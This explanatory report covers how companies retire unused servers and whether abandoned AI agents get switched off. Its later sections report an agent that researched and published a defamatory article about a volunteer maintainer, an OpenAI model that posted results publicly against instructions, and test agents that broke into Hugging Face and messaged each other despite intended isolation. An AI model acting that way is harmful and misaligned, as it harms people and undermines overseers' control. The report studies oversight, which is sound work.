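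Staff could quickly start or undo a stage by dragging the server from one group to another in the software that controlled its settings. When an owner responded, staff and the owner discussed whether to keep the server, move its work to a smaller machine or retire it.

Withdrawing functions gradually makes mistakes cheaper, because many people complain before the server stops working. Suppose a company shows a login message in the first week, restarts the server repeatedly in the second and cuts it off in the third. If somebody needs the server, the message costs the company nothing, the week of restarts costs $200 and the week without the server costs $5,000. If 60% of the people who need a server respond in the first week, 30% in the second and 10% in the third, a mistake costs $580 on average, including the week of restarts for those who respond in the third. Cutting the server off at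 once would make each mistake cost $5,000. With the $3,000 saving from the earlier example, the company should withdraw the server gradually if the chance that somebody needs it is below 84%, but should cut it off at once only if that chance is below 38%.

Microsoft put 15,000 servers through the process in seven months and received responses for 98% of them within 30 days. Brent Burtness, one of the engineers who led the work, recalls in Microsoft's *Moving from a ‘Scream Test’ to holistic lifecycle management* (2025) that "we didn’t always know who owned a server". It seems that nearly every server had someone who would respond about it, even when the records didn't identify that person. But Microsoft doesn't say what counted as a response, and a person who answers a login message may not know what the server is for.

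The programme also retired 7,000 servers and moved more than 6,000 to Azure. If the 7,000 came from the 15,000, most of them must have had somebody who responded and then let them go, because only about 300 servers drew no response. These people could have given up their servers earlier, and the most likely reason they hadn't is that nothing had required them to think about it.

Pete Apple, who helped develop the test, had expected to find only a few unused machines, but about 15% of the servers were unused. Koomey and Taylor measured 25%, but Microsoft used different thresholds and may have missed servers that background software kept busy. The 2015 account also gives 15% as the reduction in the programme's total number of servers, so the two figures may come from the same count.

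Microsoft put its savings at over $30 million a year. That is about $2,300 for each of the 13,000 servers it retired or moved, far above the $640 at Barclays. Microsoft doesn't explain the calculation, and it describes the money as "cost avoidance", which can include spending it had only expected to make.

The move to Azure probably mattered as much as the test. Leaving a server alone normally takes no effort, but during a move staff have to do something with every machine, and retiring one may be less work than moving it.

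A story on the blog of Cockroach Labs, a database company, describes the same effect on a single machine. Data centre staff had spent a year trying to find out what one server did. When they had to leave the building, they unplugged it, and one man emailed to complain that his website had stopped working. They took the server to the new site and plugged it in again. This is only an anecdote, but the staff found out what the server did by unplugging it, which nobody had been willing to do until the deadline came.

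### Showing managers the figures

Koomey and Taylor's study comes closest to testing the effect of better information alone. In *Our newest work on comatose/zombie servers, out this week*, Koomey quotes a summary of the study in which an enterprise cut the unused share of its physical servers from 30% to 8% in one year after seeing the evidence. The summary slightly understates the fall, because the 30% covers all five original facilities and the 8% covers only the four that stayed in the study, where the share started at 34%. The rounded figures imply that about 18% of the servers in the fifth facility were unused.

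Managers must have removed most of the unused servers or put them back into use. Some of the four facilities added servers during the year, which also lowers the unused share. But they would have had to quadruple their servers to get from 34% to 8% that way, and the sample sizes rule that out.

Seven facilities that joined the study in 2015 provide a rough comparison. Their managers had not yet acted on any measurements, and 23% of their servers were unused in the year when the original four were down to 8%. An industry-wide improvement is therefore unlikely to explain the fall. The comparison is still weak because facilities were not randomly assigned to the two groups, which may have differed from the start. Koomey and Taylor also don't describe what managers at the original four did after seeing their figures. Those managers may also have changed the approval process or given staff time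 to deal with unused servers.

The study also covered about 32,000 virtual machines. About 30% of them, or 9,600, were unused, compared with 3,200 of the 16,000 physical servers. The virtual machines ran on larger physical servers called hypervisors, which cost much more than standard servers. About 10% of the hypervisors were comatose too, and some had no virtual machines on them.

About a quarter of physical servers were unused in facilities that had taken no action, even though a company has to buy each server and find room for it. The price of a machine is therefore not enough to make managers look after it. Managers have even less reason to delete unused virtual machines. Deleting one frees part of a hypervisor, but the company saves money only if it then needs fewer hypervisors or licences. Virtual machines are also easier to create and harder to spot.

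Even so, the unused share was only slightly higher for virtual machines than for physical servers. Easy creation may mainly increase the numbers of both useful and unused machines, in which case the number of unused machines grows much faster than their share. Koomey and Taylor blame the same failures of measurement and management for unused machines of both types. They don't give a separate figure for virtual machines at the four facilities that cleaned up, so we can't tell whether managers there removed unused virtual machines as readily as physical ones.

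### Removing machines unless somebody objects

In Microsoft's programme, staff still asked for permission before they decommissioned a server. Some companies do the reverse and decommission a server unless somebody acts to keep it.

The simplest way to do this is to set an expiry date. The person who requests a machine states when they will stop needing it, and software removes it on that date unless somebody renews it. The marketing manager in the earlier example might ask for her competition server for 90 days, and she would get a reminder while she still remembered what it was for. If she had left by then and nobody else renewed the server, the software would remove it, whereas under the usual rule it would keep running.

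An expiry date works only if people think before they renew. A manager who clicks "renew" every quarter without checking is like the owners at Microsoft who always claimed to need their servers. The marketing manager might also let the server expire without knowing that a sales analyst relies on it, so the expiry notice should go to the server's users too.

Netflix applied the same rule to machines and disks it had already created in Amazon's cloud. Its program, Janitor Monkey, searched for unused items, such as disks that had not been attached to any machine for 30 days. According to Computerworld's *Netflix open sources Janitor Monkey*, the program emailed the owner, who could delete the item at once or mark it as an exception. If the owner did neither, the program deleted it two days later.

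Before Janitor Monkey, Netflix administrators had a tool for deleting unused items but had to find the items themselves. Dice's *Netflix Open-Sources ‘Janitor Monkey’ AWS Cleanup Tool* (2013) reports that Janitor Monkey deleted more than 5,000 items in a year, across test systems and the live service. That is Netflix's own count, and it includes disks and copies of disks, which are easier to judge than running servers. It also doesn't show how many of the deleted items somebody later missed. Janitor Monkey gives owners two days' notice, which is short for someone on holiday.

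Netflix later replaced the program with *Swabbie*, which marks an unused item, schedules its deletion, notifies the owner and checks that it is still unused just before deleting it. This last check protects a server that a colleague starts using after its owner has agreed to the removal.

Meta, which owns Facebook, has gone further with SCARF, a system that removes unused code and data. SCARF deals with whole types of data, such as a database table, rather than individual records. According to Meta's *Automating data removal* (2023), SCARF searches the company's code for references to the data and counts how often live systems read it, ignoring reads by backup software. If both checks find nothing, SCARF sends the responsible team a ticket saying that it will remove the data.

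After a set period, SCARF blocks all reads and writes to the data, so any program that still needs it gets an error. This is a scream test for data, and staff can undo the block. If nothing goes wrong during a further period of monitoring, SCARF deletes the data. None of these steps requires the team to answer the ticket.

SCARF removed 12.8 million types of data from 21 storage systems in a year, or about 35,000 a day. If an engineer had spent one minute approving each removal, the approvals would have taken more than 210,000 hours, a year's work for over 100 people. Meta could not have removed so much if a person had needed to approve each removal.

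For code, Meta's SCARF writes the change that would delete the unused code and explains why the code is dead, and an engineer reviews it (Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup*, 2023). Google has a similar system called Sensenmann, which proposes over 1,000 deletions a week and has removed nearly 5% of Google's C++ code (Norman, 2023). Engineers at both companies can still refuse a deletion. Large amounts of code have gone since software took over finding it and writing the deletions, so that work was probably a serious obstacle before.

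But code and data are easier to judge than servers. Meta and Google can search their own code for anything that refers to an item, whereas a company may have no list of the people and outside systems that connect to an old server. SCARF is also cautious. Meta gives the example of a script that an engineer once wrote to find a fault. Nobody runs the script any more, but SCARF won't delete a type of data that the script refers to until it has removed the script. The abandoned servers that Pleco dealt with posed the same problem, because they made each other appear to be in use.

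Engineers often tell the SCARF team about unneeded data that the system treats as used, and only rarely about needed data that it treats as unused. Meta gives no rate for either mistake. If SCARF wrongly targeted even one type of data in 100,000, that would be 128 types a year, although the period of blocked access should reveal most of these mistakes before any data is deleted. *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023), a research paper on the system, notes that earlier research contained little evidence of such removal on an industrial scale, so there is little to compare these results with.

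Removal by default avoids two of the obstacles, the missing owner and the effort of arranging a removal. It doesn't make mistakes less harmful, and a faulty program can repeat a mistake thousands of times. Cloudflare's outage of February 2026 began when a program of this kind requested the wrong list. SCARF's waiting periods would help there, because they give staff time to notice the error before the program permanently deletes anything.

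### A contest with belt buckles as prizes

The Uptime Institute thought companies kept unused servers more because IT departments had no incentive to remove them than because the companies feared an outage. In a passage published by Mission Critical, the institute says facilities managers or the corporate property department pay the power bill in 80% of cases.

The institute ran its Server Roundup contest to supply that incentive. Companies sent in records of the servers they had removed and the energy they had saved, along with before-and-after photographs. According to Mission Critical's *Uptime Institute Launches Server Roundup*, every entrant got a T-shirt and a badge for its website. Winners got a rodeo belt buckle, free passes to the institute's annual conference and a slot to present their work there. The prizes were worth little money, so the reward was mainly public credit.

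AOL and the media company NBCUniversal won the first contest in 2012. AOL had switched off 9,484 servers, 26% of all it had. Ken Brill, the institute's founder, celebrated at the conference in a foam hat with the figures written on it. A Mission Critical journalist who saw this asked what was left "but ridicule and contests", years after the industry had identified the problem.

It is hard to tell how many servers companies removed because of the contest, partly because the totals conflict. Mission Critical reported that entrants in the first contest removed more than 20,000 servers. The Uptime Institute (2013) announced that the number doubled in the second, which would make more than 60,000 over the two years. But the institute also gave a two-year total of 30,000 pieces of equipment. A first-year total of about 10,000 would fit both of the institute's figures, and AOL alone would account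 for nearly all of that.

Entrants also seem to have counted their savings differently. The drug distributor McKesson reported removing 586 servers in 2012 and saving 931.7 kilowatts, or about 1,590 watts a server. Sun Life reported removing 387 servers and saving 32 kilowatts, or about 83 watts a server. McKesson's machines may have been much larger, but that seems unlikely to explain a nineteenfold difference.

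Barclays, one of the winners, was already clearing out duplicate systems after the Lehman Brothers deal before the contest existed. The contest suited companies that had already removed thousands of servers, since a company that had removed none had nothing to submit. AOL won again in 2013 and 2015, and Barclays won in 2013 and 2014, so the two companies took five of the eight top places in the first four contests. The contest therefore seems to have rewarded companies already committed to the work more than it persuaded reluctant ones to begin.

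The contest may still have helped managers at the winning companies get support from senior executives. Network Computing reported that a removal programme needs that support, and a public award is easy to show to an executive. But the award went to the company, and nobody has reported whether the administrators who did the work got anything for it. If they didn't, they would have had much the same reasons as before to leave a server alone.

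### Complaints that come too late

A scream test only works if somebody needs the server during the test. If people need it at regular intervals, the chance that this happens is roughly the length of the test divided by the interval. The table assumes that staff switch the server off on a random day.

| Time switched off before removal | Needed monthly | Needed quarterly | Needed yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
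| 2 weeks | 47% | 15% | 4% |
| 30 days | 100% | 33% | 8% |
| 6 months | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 12 months | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Comcast waited 30 days before removing a server without an owner. If ten such servers each did an essential job once a year, about nine of them would draw no complaint in that time. The complaints would arrive up to 11 months later, after staff had scrapped the machines. A low error rate in the weeks after a clean-up is therefore poor evidence that the clean-up was safe. None of the company accounts includes the number of complaints in the following year.

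Staff are more likely to detect rare jobs if they run the test when they expect those jobs to run, such as at the end of the financial year. But many companies forbid changes to live systems at that time, because an outage would do the most damage then.

It is more practical to switch the server off early and keep a copy for longer than a year. The copy takes up some storage but uses no processor, licence or rack space, and staff can restore it if somebody asks. Meta also relies on backups as a last safeguard when SCARF deletes something by mistake.

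Microsoft found many machines that ran all the time, although people needed them for only a few days a month or at busy times of the year. It set the ones it moved to Azure to start when needed and stop afterwards, so it pays for the processor only during those days, and nobody has to decide whether a machine is unused. This suits rented machines best, because a physical server that is switched off still takes up rack space and becomes less likely to start again as it ages.

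Sometimes it is cheaper to remove something and rebuild it later than to maintain it. Meta's *Automating product deprecation* (2023) discusses a feature built for a large event that happens every few years. Meta thinks it is usually better to build a new one for the next event than to maintain unused code in between. A company could likewise switch off a server that prepares one report a year, if somebody knows how to produce the report without it.

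### Why one clean-up is not enough

Apple recalled that Microsoft at first expected dealing with unused machines to be "a one-time event" during the move to the cloud. But people kept creating machines after the move, and some of those also fell out of use. Stansberry compared unused servers to weeds in a garden because new ones keep appearing.

The benefit of a single clean-up can disappear within a few years. Suppose a company cuts its unused share from 25% to 8%, and another 4% of its servers fall out of use every year. After four years, the share will be back to 24%. If the company instead removes three-quarters of its unused servers every year, roughly what Koomey and Taylor's four facilities managed, the share will settle at just over 5% before each clean-up. The real figure would probably be higher, because the servers left after a clean-up tend to be the hardest to judge.

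Microsoft now reviews its machines every six months, both in the cloud and in its remaining data centres. Staff ask who still uses each one and whether they can shut it down or move it. The company says it has also corrected its ownership records, so staff know whom to ask. Its software sends developers a list of machines to deal with and a link to the page where they can remove them. In a trial, one group removed 233 items from its cloud accounts and saved more than $15,000 a month, or about $64 an item.

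Apple puts the overall saving at 15% to 20% of computing costs, depending on the part of the company. An earlier Microsoft infographic (2017) claimed a 38% reduction in cloud spending. Both figures include savings from moving work to smaller machines and using machines more fully, so neither measures the saving from switching off unused ones. Microsoft also sells Azure and the tools it credits for the savings, which gives it a reason to present the savings favorably.

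Regular removal also needs staff. Gala and Chatha explain that Comcast dealt with queues at its busiest teams by taking some slow steps out of the main process, so that teams could do them separately under a change approved in advance. At sites with no permanent staff, it grouped removals so that one visit could cover several servers. These changes reduced the work of removing servers but did not make anyone surer that a server was unused.

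Comcast also began to ask for removals much earlier. Every project that installs new equipment now has to list the old equipment it will replace, and staff mark those machines in the CMDB as likely candidates for removal. At that point the company still has a project team that knows what the old server does and a budget to remove it. But the rule doesn't cover servers whose work ends without a replacement. When a competition ends, for example, nobody replaces its website, so no new project lists the server.

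## When an abandoned AI agent is noticed, does anyone switch it off?

There is much less evidence about abandoned AI agents than about unused servers, because companies have only recently started running agents in large numbers. An abandoned agent is one that stays enabled after its owner or operator has left or stopped attending to it. Surveys from 2026 show that companies often discover agents they didn't know about, and that many enabled agents haven't run for months. None of the surveys measures how long an agent stays on after somebody notices it.

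Whether a noticed agent gets switched off also depends on what it is doing. An agent that has stopped running does nothing for the moment, but it may hold credentials that still work. One that is still sending emails or changing code could do harm every day until someone stops it. A company might quickly stop an agent that sends strange emails and still ignore hundreds of idle ones, so no single switch-off rate can describe them all.

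### Where the figures come from

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling AI agents, paid for the survey and wrote the questions with the alliance. In the same month, the alliance ran a separate survey of 228 professionals on who controls agents' access to company systems, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* Aembit, which sells access controls for software, probably sponsored this second survey, since ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* mentions a survey commissioned by Aembit with very similar findings.

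ITPro's article is mainly about a survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals by Salt Security, which also used data from hundreds of its customers' systems. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* that Arrakis Security examined agents directly, analysing thousands of them in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks.

| Study | Evidence | Who paid | Finding closest to the question |
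|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, on incidents | Answers from 418 professionals | Token Security | 21% have a formal process for decommissioning agents |
| Cloud Security Alliance, on access | Answers from 228 professionals | Probably Aembit | 15% are unsure who is responsible when an agent does something unwanted |
| Arrakis Security | Records of thousands of agents | Arrakis Security | 76% of enabled agents had not run for 60 days |
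| Salt Security | Answers from over 380 professionals, and customer data | Salt Security | 17.5% can automatically stop a misbehaving agent |

All the sponsors sell remedies for the problems they measured, so they had a reason to ask questions that would make those problems look serious. People who have had trouble with agents may also be more likely to answer a survey about them. Arrakis's figures don't depend on anyone's opinion, but its customers had already decided they needed help with security.

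### Agents that nobody knew about

In the survey of 418 people, 82% said their organization had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41% said this had happened more than once. In its press release headline, the alliance claims that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but respondents were describing agents their organizations had already found. The alliance doesn't report how many of these agents staff then disabled, added to their records or ignored. The share of organizations that still have unknown agents could be lower than 82%, if staff dealt with everything they found, or higher, because an organization that never looks won't discover any.

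We also can't infer much from the 82% about how many agents are unknown. If the IT department had a 99% chance of knowing about each agent, there would still be an 82% chance that at least one of a company's 170 agents was unknown.

Respondents most often found unknown agents in internal automation or scripting tools (51%) and on platforms for building with language models (47%). Employees can often set up agents there without buying anything or asking the IT department, much as they can open cloud accounts that the department doesn't know about.

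Most respondents (68%) were highly confident that they had a clear view of their organization's agents. If both percentages cover everyone in the survey, at least half of the respondents were confident and had also discovered an unknown agent in the past year. A team that has just found and recorded a dozen unknown agents could reasonably be more confident than it was before, though the alliance sees the two answers as contradictory.

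After finding an agent, staff need to know who can decide what happens to it. In the survey of 228, 28% of respondents said that security or IT was responsible when an agent did something unwanted, 25% said development or engineering, and 18% said the business or product owner. So about 70% could name a department, although Help Net Security claimed in its headline that at most companies "nobody knows" who owns agents' access. People who can name a department may still not be able to name a person who remembers what the agent is for. Software like the system tested at Sola Security might find that person, but the person may have no authority over the agent.

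The way an agent logs in can also make it hard to tell who owns it. At 43% of organizations, agents use shared or generic accounts, and at 31% they can act under a human user's identity. Only 36% give agents their own identities. These figures overlap because many organizations use more than one method. An administrator who sees an unfamiliar agent using a shared account may not be able to tell from the logs which team set it up.

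### Known agents that have stopped running

A dormant agent is one that is enabled and holds credentials but has not run for a stated period. The share of agents that are dormant depends heavily on the period chosen. Arrakis found that 76% of enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180 days.

Some agents run only monthly or quarterly, as Pogorelec notes, but they account for little of the 76%. A monthly agent would never go 60 days without running. An agent that runs every 91 days would count as dormant for 31 of them, or about a third of the time, so even if a fifth of all the agents ran quarterly, they would add only about seven percentage points. They would add nothing to the 44%, because a quarterly agent never goes 180 days without running.

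Some agents may be waiting for a rare event, like the disaster-recovery servers that monitoring software wrongly flags as unused. An agent that handles product recalls might not run for two years and still be needed. Arrakis measured only the time since each agent's last run, so its figures may include agents on standby as well as those that nobody wants. The 44% is still better evidence of neglect than the 76%.

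The share is higher than the 25% of physical servers that Koomey and Taylor found comatose under their six-month rule. But Arrakis's customers may not be typical, and many of the agents may have been experiments that nobody put to regular use. People who try five versions of an agent and keep one may never disable the other four.

Pogorelec reports that Tal Baron, the chief executive of Arrakis, thinks agents have no owner in most companies, so nobody removes them once people stop using them. This sounds much like what happens with servers, but it is Baron's explanation, not a measured result. Pogorelec doesn't say how many of the dormant agents had an owner or how many the companies had already noticed. If nobody had noticed them, they are evidence about monitoring, not about what people do with an agent once they suspect it is unused.

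Dormant agents can also start again. About a quarter of those that Arrakis found, or about 19% of all the enabled agents, had a web address through which somebody outside the organization could start them without an identity check. An agent started this way has the same access to company systems that it had when in use.

Companies seem to take more care setting agents up than retiring them. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey of 418 people, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 59% said their organization clearly documented what its agents were for, and 68% said it reviewed the agents' permissions. But only 21% said it had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 19% were highly confident that it fully retired them. If the same people answered these questions, at least 47% worked for organizations that review agents' permissions but have no formal process for removing agents.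 A reviewer there may well notice an unused agent but would have no set procedure for removing it.

That doesn't prove that the reviewer leaves the agent on, because an engineer in a company with five agents can disable one without a formal process. A formal process can also be slow. Dell's process for its servers took 64 days on average. The low confidence may be more worrying than the missing processes, because it suggests that even some people who retire agents aren't sure they have removed all of an agent's access.

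### Known agents that are still acting

In Salt Security's survey, 49.8% of respondents had confirmed or suspected that an agent at their organization had done something unintended, unexpected or unauthorized in the past 12 months. Only 17.5% could automatically stop an agent that behaved unexpectedly. Most could only intervene by hand or take the whole application offline.

The 17.5% measures what software can do without a person, not how long people take. An engineer watching an agent may be able to disable it by hand within a minute. But nobody is closely watching an abandoned agent, so someone first has to notice it, work out what it is, and decide whether they are allowed to stop it.

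Organizations could take a while to switch off an abandoned agent even after they notice it. More than six in ten of Salt's respondents thought they would need hours or days of manual work to reconstruct what a particular agent had done the previous day. Anyone unsure whether an unfamiliar agent is doing useful work would want that information before switching it off.

The alliance's larger survey also suggests that companies mostly rely on people to intervene. Asked what happens when an agent exceeds its scope, 38% said a human had to approve the action, 24% said the system logged it, and 11% said the system blocked it automatically. Requiring approval works well while the approver is paying attention. If the approver has left the company, the agent may be stuck until somebody else finds out, which is at least safer than letting it continue. Logging doesn't stop the agent, and 59% of organizations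 said they monitored their agents only periodically.

Most organizations have some way to stop an agent they know about. In the survey of 228, the most common methods were disabling the agent's identity and cancelling its active sessions. Many organizations could also shut down the machine it ran on, and only a small share had no method at all. The surveys don't show whether people use these methods when an agent has no attentive owner.

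The one published timing for agents in general comes from a survey by Akeyless, which sells software for managing credentials. Companies took about 14 hours to detect an incident involving an agent's access and about a week to remedy it, according to the blog post *Your Agents Are Already Out of Bounds*. A team could disable the agent on the first day and spend the rest of the week replacing credentials and checking for damage, so the figures don't establish the post's suggestion that an agent can keep running with a compromised key for days. They also cover only security incidents, which people already consider urgent. An agent that is merely old and unexplained would probably get less attention.

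### The agent that attacked a volunteer

Outside organizations, the evidence comes from individual cases. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts, wrote about one of them in a series of blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026).

Matplotlib's volunteers had been receiving many poor contributions written with AI tools, so they required a person who understood the code to be involved in every contribution. In February 2026, an account named MJ Rathbun submitted a small change meant to make the library faster. The account belonged to an AI agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent tool that people run on their own devices. Shambaugh closed the request, partly because the volunteers had set that task aside for newcomers who wanted to learn.

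The agent then searched for information about Shambaugh and wrote an article of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and of rejecting the code out of ego and fear of competition. It published the article on its own website on 11 February and linked to it from the discussion of the code. Shambaugh says the agent presented invented details as facts. The agent later published an apology, but the article stayed online.

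Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, wrote the next day that the agent was still active across many open-source projects and that it wasn't clear whether its owner was paying attention. Shambaugh had asked the owner to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred. In his next post on The Shamblog, he reported that nobody had claimed the agent and that he had no way to trace its owner.

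Shambaugh then looked at the agent's activity on GitHub, using a method a reader had suggested. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the attack about eight hours in. It was still submitting code to other projects the following week. In his third post on The Shamblog, he asked everyone who ran an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. Anyone claiming it had to send him a unique key and post the same key from one of the agent's accounts.

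The operator eventually came forward anonymously. They had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software, and had told it to find projects, submit code and write a blog by itself. When it reported comments from other people, the operator usually told it to respond on its own. After it passed on the complaints about the attack, the operator told it, "you should act more professional." They said they had not ordered the article or read it before the agent published it.

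Shambaugh can't verify this account. He estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instructions, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. Willison mentions that some readers doubted how autonomous the agent was. The regular activity through three nights is good evidence that software did the work, but it doesn't show who chose the target. If the operator ordered the attack, they knew from the start what the agent was doing and kept it running as part of the plan.

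The agent ran for six more days after the attack. Shambaugh writes that the operator never explained why, and he guesses that they were too curious about the experiment to end it. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub activity stopped the day before he published his fourth post. His posts were attracting a lot of attention by then, so we can't tell whether the activity stopped because of his request, the publicity or something else.

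MJ Rathbun was not strictly an abandoned agent, because its operator was still answering its messages. It looked abandoned to everyone else, since it kept working and nobody took responsibility for it. Shambaugh noticed it straight away and wanted it to stop, but he could not reach the operator. The operator knew about at least some of the complaints and could have stopped the agent at any time, but responded with one sentence of advice. The agent was switched off at most six days after the operator learned of the complaints.

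### Who could have stopped it

Shambaugh could protect his own project but could not stop the agent. He closed its request. GitHub also lets users report an account's behaviour to support staff, or block the account, which prevents it from interacting with their projects and sending them notifications. But if Shambaugh blocked the agent, it could still approach maintainers of other projects, and nothing he could do on GitHub would affect the machine it ran on.

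Other people may have tried to stop the agent. Two commenters on Shambaugh's blog wrote that people had filled the agent's pages with a test phrase that makes Claude, Anthropic's language model, refuse to continue. They thought this was why Claude had refused to discuss the case with Shambaugh. The agent kept submitting code anyway. Its operator was switching between models from several companies, so a phrase that affected only one of them would not have been enough to stop it.

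Suspending or deleting the account would have stopped the submissions and probably taken the attack offline, because GitHub also hosted the agent's website. The agent itself would have kept running, and its operator could have opened another account. Deleting the account would have destroyed the public record of what the agent did, and Shambaugh asked GitHub's staff not to do this. A platform can stop an agent's submissions and preserve the record by suspending the account and keeping its contents, much as a careful administrator unplugs a server before scrapping it.

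The companies that supplied the language models could have refused to serve the operator, but only after working out which customer was running the agent. The operator said they had used several suppliers so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. If one supplier had cut them off, they might just have switched to another.

Only the operator could stop the agent completely. They eventually deleted its virtual machine and the server it ran on, as described in Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* According to its GitHub profile, the agent would "cease all activity indefinitely" and its internal structure was now unrecoverable. The deletion also destroyed evidence. Shambaugh had wanted the history of the file that defined the agent's personality, which could have shown whether the operator or the agent had written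 the more combative lines, such as "Don't stand down," but the operator shared only a copy of the file.

Willison compares the case with AI Village, a public experiment whose agents had sent well-known programmers unwanted "acts of kindness" the previous December. He considers MJ Rathbun's attack much worse. AI Village also has known organizers, so anyone who objects knows where to complain. MJ Rathbun's operator contacted Shambaugh only after Shambaugh had attracted worldwide attention.

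### When everyone knows whose agent it is

In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), OpenAI describes stopping one of its own agent systems, a model built to work alone for very long periods. A limited group of staff were using the model under monitoring when it began doing things they had not allowed. For example, staff told it to post some results only to the company's internal chat, but it also published them on GitHub because the public project it was working on asked contributors to do that.

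OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and built a monitor that reviews a whole task instead of one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards since.

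OpenAI doesn't say when staff first noticed the behaviour or how long they took to pause access, so it's unclear how quick the response was. Its account does show that the company stopped the model without having to search for an owner or ask outsiders for help. The case was also easy because few people were using the model, staff were already watching it for trouble, and the company could bring it back after making changes.

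Even there, stopping the agent could not undo everything it had done. OpenAI quickly closed the model's submission on GitHub, but other participants had already seen the method in it. At least six later record-setting submissions to the same project cited it, including one by a model from Anthropic. Here the others gained a useful idea, but if the agent had published somebody's personal information, closing the submission would not have undone that either.

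OpenAI's new monitor can pause a task and alert the user, who reviews it and decides whether the model may continue. If nobody responds, the task presumably stays paused, whereas MJ Rathbun kept working unless its operator stopped it. But the monitor pauses a task only when it detects something suspicious, so an abandoned agent doing harmless but pointless work might never trigger it.

A month later, in August 2026, OpenAI stopped much more than one model in response to two events. During a test, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an upcoming model called Astra had shown signs of dangerous hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. Pogorelec writes that an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems,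 found that about 1,200 agents in the test had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI paused a major training run and restricted the running of code, then assessed each workload before letting it resume. A significant number stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. Anyone who wanted a workload back had to show that it was safe, whereas in most server clean-ups the person who wants a machine switched off has to show that nobody needs it. OpenAI could impose this rule because it owned all the workloads and had just had a serious incident. A company with a few hundred idle agents could impose the same rule, but without an incident it would be under much less pressure to do so.

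## Which reasons for leaving servers running also apply to AI agents?

Most of the reasons unused servers are left running also apply to AI agents, but how strongly they apply depends on whether the agent still runs. An agent that hasn't run for six months is much like an unused server. It costs little, nobody complains about it, and whoever removes it gains almost nothing. An agent that still runs is harder to recognize as abandoned, but it can do more harm, which gives somebody a reason to stop it.

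| Why people leave a server on | Agent that has stopped running | Agent that still acts |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring doesn't show disuse | Weaker, because the last run has a date | Stronger, because the agent looks busy |
| Records don't show its purpose | Weaker if its instructions survive | Weaker if its instructions survive |
| Its owner is missing or has left | About the same | Stronger if the operator is outside any organization |
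| People fear breaking something | Weaker | Stronger, unless staff can safely pause it |
| Nobody gains by removing it | About the same | Weaker once the harm is visible |

### Telling whether anyone needs it

Virus scans and backups keep an unused server's processor busy, which can make the server look like it is in use. The platforms that run agents usually record each run, so an administrator can sort the agents by the date they last ran, much as Arrakis Security did.

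An agent that still acts passes any test of idleness. Microsoft is trying out such a test for the identities that agents use to sign in to company systems, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a page summarizing changes to Microsoft's documentation. After 60 days without activity the software notifies the agent's owner, after 90 days it disables the identity, and after 455 days it deletes it. An agent that emails a sales summary every morning to a manager who left two years ago would never trigger the 60-day notice. MJ Rathbun, which submitted code day and night, would not have triggered it either.

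Network connections helped IBM's researchers find unused servers, but they are a poor way to find abandoned agents. An agent makes requests instead of answering them, and it will log in, read records and send messages whether or not anybody wants the results. The administrator has to find out what happens to the agent's output, for example whether anyone opens the sales summary.

The 90-day rule can also disable an agent that people need. There are 92 days from 1 July to 1 October, so an agent that runs only on the first day of each quarter would lose its access two days before its next run. An owner who reads the notice at the end of August can prevent this. If nobody does, the agent stays disabled for a year before the software deletes it, whereas Comcast allowed 30 days for a server without an owner. A year is long enough for almost any annual job to fall due and for somebody to complain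 that it didn't run.

### Finding out what it was for

Developers usually write an agent's instructions in ordinary language. A technician has to infer an unfamiliar server's purpose from the programs on it, but an agent's instructions might read "every Friday, copy the new entrants' addresses to the sales list". From this, the technician can learn what the agent does and which department to ask.

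However, the instructions may not survive. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?*, whose author works for the compliance software company Sprinto, warns that people overwrite old instructions and that logs expire under rules written for day-to-day operations. It gives the example of an agent that helped decide who could have a loan for 18 months. Two years after the company replaces the agent, a customer's lawyer asks why the customer was refused. The final version of the agent's instructions doesn't answer that, because the instructions may have been different at the time of the refusal.

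Staff can disable an agent and keep its files and logs, so the risk of losing evidence is a good reason to delay deleting it, but not to leave it running.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that when a team sets up an agent outside the approved process, nobody may have documented its purpose or reviewed its permissions, and nobody is likely to formally retire it. A technician could ask the agent what it is for, but language models can give confident but wrong answers.

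### Finding someone to ask

Companies that use Microsoft's software now have better ownership records for new agents than most companies have for old servers. Microsoft distinguishes an agent's "owners", who manage its settings and credentials, from its "sponsors", who are accountable for its purpose and decide when to retire it. Every agent identity must have at least one sponsor. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, the sponsor is by default the person who made the agent, according to the consultancy Simform.

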